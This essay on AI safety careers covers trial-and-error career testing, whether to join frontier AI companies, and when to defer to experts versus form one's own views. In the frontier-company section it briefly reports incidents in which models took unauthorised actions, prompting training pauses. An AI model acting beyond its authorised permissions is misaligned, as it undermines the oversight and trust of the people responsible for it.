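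A researcher who left technical work in 2024 to co-direct the Cambridge AI Safety Hub argued for unusual jobs from their own experience. They had almost turned the job down, and later thought it at least ten times as good as what they would have done otherwise. They urged aspiring researchers to consider management, grantmaking or running programmes, where they believed far fewer people apply. Two readers asked for numbers, and one suspected that these jobs might be just as competitive because people without technical training can apply too. Clay's figures give that suspicion some support. None of the three non-research fellowships accepted more than 2% of applicants, whereas the research fellowships accepted up to 5%. Fellowships are not jobs, so these figures don't rule out less competition for the jobs the researcher recommended, but the advice is only useful if those jobs are in fact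 less competitive than research.

The audience for this advice is also unusual, because people who have come up through research programmes have heard the case for research many times. Telling them about other work probably corrects an imbalance. MATS has since added a track for founders and people who build up the field. If enough programmes do the same, the imbalance will shrink and Clay's advice will become less useful.

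### A trial that could fail

Alex Lawsen, who managed the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, described a programmer who writes excellent code so fast that GPT-4 is no help. The programmer wants to work on AI safety and hears that real progress comes from people who work out the whole problem from first principles. So they set out to become one of these "philosopher kings" and neglect programming, which they do best.

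Lawsen declined to say which of the two roles is more valuable in general. He thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would be equally good at both, and expected the difference in ability to be large. Suppose conceptual research is twice as valuable as engineering when people do both equally well. If the programmer is five times as good at engineering as at conceptual research, engineering is still 2.5 times as valuable for them to do.

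To find out which role suits them, people need to try hard enough to fail, as Lawsen put it. This means being able to describe, before they start, a result that would convince them it isn't working. Someone who reads about a subject for an hour and a half a week can carry on for six months without learning whether they are any good at it. Lawsen would rather they spent ten hours of a weekend writing a report on part of the field and sent it to people who could tell them if it was nonsense.

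How much you learn from a trial depends on its difficulty. In an invented example, you start with a 20% chance of being excellent at conceptual research. Passing an easy trial, which 95% of excellent people and 80% of everyone else would pass, raises that chance only to 23%. Passing a hard one, which 70% of excellent people and 10% of everyone else would pass, raises it to 64%, and failing it lowers the chance to about 8%. This is why people who protect themselves from failure learn so little. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lawsen, said she had protected herself this way in an earlier research job by hiding her drafts and delaying publication.

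Job applications can also be a trial, if people read the results correctly. Lawsen had met people who concluded they had failed after four very competitive employers rejected them in the late rounds. He told them they hadn't applied to enough places. Twenty early-stage rejections would be a better reason to stop for now, though the right number depends on the field.

The trial also has to resemble the job. Rodriguez pointed out that people often test themselves with an independent project when the job they want comes with a manager. If they struggle to stay motivated alone, they may wrongly conclude that they are bad at research. The opposite mistake happens too. Employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. You would ideally try a few weeks of each path before choosing.

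A good trial, like the single interview that Yudkowsky recommended, is informative regardless of why the advice appealed to you. But Lawsen added that people without a secure fallback should arrange one first, because failing is frightening and can be expensive.

### Jobs at frontier AI companies

The advice not to work at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, is different because it rests mainly on a claim about the world. Critics say these companies are speeding up the development of systems that nobody knows how to control. They also say that the companies turn much of their safety research into better products, and that anyone good enough to get hired could do useful work elsewhere. If the critics are right, the advice holds for bold and timid readers alike. A reader who likes the advice because they distrust big companies by temperament can't conclude from this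 that the companies are safe.

Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, concludes that "it's complicated". Most roles probably speed up AI development, which Koehler considers a strong reason to stay away. But safety and security staff can work directly on the largest risks, with better access to models and computing power than they would have outside. A responsible company could also set standards that others copy. Koehler isn't persuaded by the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway, since a company that makes you an offer presumably expects you to do it better than the next candidate.

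Temperament matters more when you consider how the job might change you. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells people who hope to influence AI companies from inside that they are deluded and should quit. Koehler also warns that colleagues can change your views for bad reasons, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. People who know that money and approval sway them have an extra reason to refuse such a job. But being incorruptible is not enough reason to accept one, because an incorruptible engineer can still speed up a dangerous project.

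Recent events give some support to both sides. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken steps to pause training while they investigate incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions, partly in response to such concerns. That suggests employees can have some influence, although the incidents were themselves a good reason to pause. In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at the two companies for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to Fortune, he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Coxon is better placed than most outsiders to judge their priorities, but even if he is right, a safety researcher who stayed could be doing more good than harm.

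## Deferring to experts or forming one's own view

A mathematics student in Germany who joined EA in 2012 came to regret how much she had deferred to it, doing things mainly because people she trusted seemed to recommend them. From about 2015 to 2019, she thought the community's main message was that she shouldn't trust her own judgement, though nobody explained whom she should trust instead. She gave up political work because she believed EAs saw little value in it, and stopped trying for good grades because she expected to work at an EA organisation anyway. In 2018 she applied for about seven jobs, all at EA organisations, and reached the last stage four times without being hired. Almost three years after graduating, she became a data analyst in the British civil service, where she was much happier and was soon promoted.

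Neel Nanda heard nearly the opposite when he entered AI safety a few years later. He recalls in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that people told him to form an "inside view", here meaning a conclusion reached through one's own model and arguments. (Forecasters use the term for an intuitive judgement that ignores base rates.) He thought this meant he had to settle whether AI safety was a real problem, and which research was best, before he graduated. That seemed impossible, and he almost gave up on the field. During his year of internships he asked researchers how their work was supposed to reduce the risk, and one at OpenAI said he had started without clear views and formed them gradually. Nanda then joined Anthropic without being sure it was his best option, and found that his views developed as he worked.

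The mathematics graduate later thought her real mistake was deferring to a vague authority ("the community") on a vague question ("what should I be doing?"), rather than simply deferring too much. She could sensibly have asked 80,000 Hours which roles in a given field were promising, but no panel of experts had studied which jobs she would be good at. She had also followed a garbled version of the advice. 80,000 Hours was telling people to keep their options open and have a backup plan, but she heard that EA organisations were desperate for talent.

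She had taken warnings about doing accidental harm to mean that she shouldn't trust herself even with ordinary career decisions. Someone who had helped spread those warnings replied that they always told listeners who were inclined to heed such warnings to discount them. That caveat is very close to Alexander's advice, but it apparently didn't reach someone who needed it.

### One agenda out of ten

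Nanda considered four reasons to form an inside view. The obvious one is to have truer beliefs, but this largely didn't convince him, since he could easily find people who were smarter than him and had thought about a problem for longer. He agreed that a community needs people who check its arguments, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. One reader thought this was too low, because the arguments for AI safety had improved a lot once more people published their own. Motivation mattered most to Nanda, since he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He also thought good research requires an inside view, because researchers make many small decisions every day and need their own sense of what is going on.

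Only the argument about truth depends on whether you are more likely to be right than the expert. You can accept that the expert probably knows better and still need a view of your own to do good work.

Nanda imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. If you trust them equally, you should give each a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks you would get much more done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on their agenda, even if only one of the ten is correct.

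This depends on what happens to work that is split ten ways. Call the progress you make on an agenda f(s), where s is the share of your time you spend on it, and suppose that only progress on the correct agenda counts. Splitting your time equally gives you f(0.1) for certain. Picking one agenda gives you a 10% chance of f(1), so it is better on average if:

f(1) > 10 × f(0.1)

If progress is proportional to time, splitting time evenly among ten agendas is as good as spending it all on one. If progress grows with the square of time, because the early years are mostly spent learning the basics, then a tenth of the time produces a hundredth of the progress, and picking one agenda is ten times as good. But if the first few weeks are the most productive, as they might be for someone looking for obvious mistakes in all ten agendas, splitting is better. Most research takes years to master, so Nanda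 is probably right about researchers. A grantmaker who can afford to fund all ten agendas is in a different position, and Nanda himself wanted nearly every safety researcher with an agenda to get funding, including those whose agendas he thought were worthless.

The example is compatible with a lot of deference. Adopting somebody's whole agenda means deferring to them at least for a while, and one of Nanda's top priorities at Anthropic was to absorb as many of his mentor's ideas as possible. But it matters how people choose an agenda. If 100 newcomers pick at random among ten agendas, each agenda gets about ten of them, whereas if they all follow the most famous researcher, the other nine agendas get nobody.

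Nanda therefore keeps track of two views. He tries hard to form his own view, but he defers a lot on big decisions, which he makes using an all-things-considered view that also gives weight to other people's opinions.

A commenter on *ingroup deference*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about when to trust one's own community, thought that all-things-considered probabilities should very rarely guide decisions. Say you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. If you average the two expected values, $900 and $10, you get $455. The arithmetic is correct, but it only counts against deferring by averaging probabilities and payoffs separately. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right and works through both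 cases also gets $455.

### Drivers, tinkerers and donors

Joey Savoie argued in *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) that people should defer less as they learn more, so neither "defer more" nor "defer less" is good advice for everyone. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust a mechanic, but a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on cars may find that the mechanic knows surprisingly little about a rare engine part.

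He applied this to two imaginary donors. John has read one book about EA, has a settled career and doesn't want to spend much time on the subject. He donates 10% to charities recommended by GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good. Savoie thinks this is ideal. Sally has run a university group, works at an EA organisation and has spent several dozen hours looking into opportunities that few others know about. She divides her donation equally among the movement's grantmaking funds because the people who run them are more experienced. Savoie calls this "a real loss", since Sally could easily have been a grantmaker herself.

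It is a loss if Sally's research goes to waste. But she could send her notes to the grantmakers and let them decide, so they have her information and she still benefits from their experience.

Savoie also drew up a table, which he didn't expect to be perfectly accurate:

| Experience in EA | Example of a question to defer on | Example of a question to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Low: one book, an hour a week or less for under a year | Which specific charities are best? | Is GiveWell the best charity evaluator? |
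| Medium: three books, one to two years in a local group | Which unfamiliar causes are worth considering? | Which cause is best to focus on? |
| High: two years leading a group, one year at an EA organisation | What should a particular organisation plan to do? | What are my own ethical trade-offs? |
| Very high: years of full-time work | Which of two similar charities is better? | What are the biggest weaknesses of current EA views? |

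Beginners have some questions to investigate for themselves here, and veterans still defer on others, such as how two malaria charities compare. Savoie particularly wanted people to think for themselves when the answer depends on their values. For example, GiveWell can estimate how many lives a malaria charity saves, but it is much less confident about how to weigh extra income against lives saved.

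The table's weakness is that it measures experience by time spent in EA. Buck Shlegeris had also written in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020) that people who have been in EA longer generally have better opinions. Richard Ngo replied that this isn't true of questions the movement gets systematically wrong, because long-standing members will have absorbed the mistake more fully. Experience in a field is safer to rely on if there are ways to detect the field's mistakes.

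Savoie's readers disagreed about which way most people err. Stefan Schubert thought many effective altruists defer too little. He said people naturally give too much weight to their own beliefs, and he doubted the movement had corrected for this enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, questioned whether effective altruists were especially deferential, since law students and graduate students also copy opinions but seldom admit it. He still thought more people in effective altruism should defer less, especially on when advanced AI will arrive, though he granted that some should defer more.

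When a reader asked for examples of too little deference, Schubert answered that they would depend on your view of the underlying question. He saw people working on projects he considered much less effective than the usual EA priorities, but anyone who liked those projects would see good independent thinking. That makes the dispute very hard to settle by counting cases. Savoie's counterexamples have the same problem. He noted that experienced people had advised against starting both the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship and Bankman-Fried's FTX. He thought both had turned out to be hugely valuable, but FTX collapsed five months after he wrote this.

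### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes a much stronger case for deference. Lewis argues that you should almost always give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows nothing else should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too, because the fact that an opinion is his own doesn't make it more reliable.

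Averaging also cancels out errors. If people make independent errors, the average of 100 guesses is typically a tenth as far off as a single guess. But people in a close community read the same blogs and talk to each other. If half the variance in their errors comes from something they all share, averaging 100 guesses reduces the typical error by only about 29%.

Averaging can even move you in the wrong direction. Emrik, a commenter on Savoie's post, imagined two people who both start with odds of 1 to 6 that a claim is true and then see different evidence. One ends up at 2 to 1 and the other at 1 to 2. The second person's evidence tripled their odds, so it should also triple the first person's, to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Averaging would instead make the first person less confident. You can only work out the right update if you know how the other person reached their opinion.

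Lewis also recognised that if Beatrice moves to 60% after talking to Adam and reports only that figure, the next person who averages everyone's opinions will count part of Adam's twice. He recommended telling others what you believe before adjusting for other people's opinions, and usually keeping the all-things-considered view for yourself. Separating the two views also helps answer the objection that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. You can spend years on an unpopular idea while accepting that it is probably wrong, because the field benefits if a few such ideas succeed. Lewis conceded that many people may not be able to tolerate working this way, and Nanda, who needs to believe in his work, might be one of them.

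Double counting may well affect forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a date have worked it out themselves, and that the community's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. The same month, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whom they relied on for these forecasts. They most often named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. These answers suggest more independent thinking than Clarke feared, though people with their own view had more reason to respond. One person also admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had largely shaped what they thought was their own view.

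Lewis was highly confident that EAs and rationalists are not modest enough, but he also complained that they fawn over a few of their own "thought leaders". If he is right, the same person may need to defer more to economists and less to the movement's leading figures, so people can't always be sorted into those who defer too much and those who defer too little.

*Ingroup deference* proposes a test for how far to trust your own community. If its members started with ordinary beliefs and changed their minds after studying a question, it makes sense to move towards their views. If their beliefs were unusual from the start, those beliefs may only reflect who joined, and it makes more sense to move towards outsiders' views. One commenter objected that EAs had always been unusually open to science-fiction scenarios, and that events were increasingly proving them right. A good record is a reason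 to trust people, but outsiders can see the same record, so you would still have to explain why they find it less convincing.

Deferring to authority is a separate matter, because you can carry out a decision without believing it was right. An engineer can tell a manager that another design looks better and still build the one the manager chose, and large projects depend on this. But if employees feel they also have to agree with the plan, outsiders may mistake the whole staff's agreement for independent support of one manager's opinion. Nanda thinks engineers, research assistants and operations staff can do great work without an inside view, as long as they find someone they trust to advise them.

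### Saying whom you are following

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen listed the harms of deferring in *Dangers of deference* (2022). People who copy a conclusion usually don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't update it properly when new evidence comes in. They may also copy something the expert said only for public relations. Choosing whom to follow by how many others already do makes all of this worse. One reader called deference parasitic and urged people not to be afraid of being wrong. Benson-Tilsen replied that the world is too complicated for a blunt "just defer less", and that it is better to understand which kinds of deference do harm. Another reader suggested that "defer less" might be bad advice for the average person but good advice for the average EA. Benson-Tilsen agreed because he thought EAs were especially deferential, though neither offered data.

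Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in late 2025 in *The problem of graceful deference*. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose, he would explain how it might help to control AI. He now wishes he had said it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting and he himself knew mathematics. He thinks so many people followed Yudkowsky that the field put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He proposes that people keep deferring where necessary but say when they are doing it, so that critics can respond to one person's argument instead of an apparent consensus.

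Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy for years, replied that the mistakes were obvious at the time. He thought anyone planning to spend a career on AI risk could have read the background material and formed their own judgement first. Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one of these questions would take at least a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers not to try so hard to defer.

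Wei Dai has the better argument about this example. If 50 people announce that they are following Yudkowsky, nobody will mistake them for 50 independent opinions, but all 50 will still be working on decision theory. Their honesty would help mainly by making it easier to see that hardly anyone had checked the strategy.

*11 ways to be less deferential*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives more direct advice. Its author often hears people worry that others defer too much, and almost never hears the reverse, except from their own friends and therapists and from people who know cranks. The author suggests accepting that you will be ignorant and have opinions anyway, and starting with broad questions that need less technical knowledge, such as whether to stop AI development. When someone doesn't seem to make sense in conversation, the author recommends assuming that they don't, rather than that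 you are a fool.

That last suggestion could help a timid reader, but a crank already follows it. The author admits to possibly not being deferential enough, and so may need the opposite advice, as may the readers who like the suggestion most.

### Sorting by question

Reversing the advice doesn't work very well here. Someone who loves being told to think for themselves would have to consider deferring instead, but they would still need to know whom to defer to and about what. The mathematics graduate had already tried deferring without working out either of these.

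Savoie's approach is better because it starts with a particular question. Nanda is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians get feedback on whether their proofs work. You know far more than any expert about what motivates you or what you find easy, so even Lewis exempts tastes and personal circumstances from modesty. It also helps to know how large an expert's staff is. Matthew Dahlhausen, who works on climate change, warned in reply to Savoie that donors extend their trust in GiveWell to funds with a tenth of its staff or less.

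Sorting by experience is harder because people have to rate themselves. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen describes newcomers at workshops who ask established researchers what is important. He never found a way to make them see that they were absorbing a consensus. A commenter on *why defensive writing is bad for community epistemics* wrote that following someone because you are confident they are worth following is more likely to turn out well than following them to make up for a lack of confidence. That seems right, but the underconfident people Yudkowsky worries about may struggle to tell which they are doing.

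Checking one belief is easier than working out what type of person you are. Benson-Tilsen suggests looking for signs that you are deferring, such as being unable to recall the evidence for a claim or say what would change your mind. Shlegeris borrows a method from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will still check the rest. He recommends writing out the whole argument for your work in the same way, from what you do each day to the good it is supposed to achieve, and marking every step you take on trust.

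Marking which steps of an argument you take from other people is useful whether you are timid or overconfident. A timid person may discover that they understand more of the argument than they thought, and an overconfident one may discover that a crucial step rests on something a famous philosopher said. This doesn't settle how many such steps are too many. Nanda's own account of why AI is dangerous still relied on other people for several steps, including the assumption that anyone will build human-level AI. But once you have marked the steps, you know which ones to investigate first and whose change of mind should make you reconsider.
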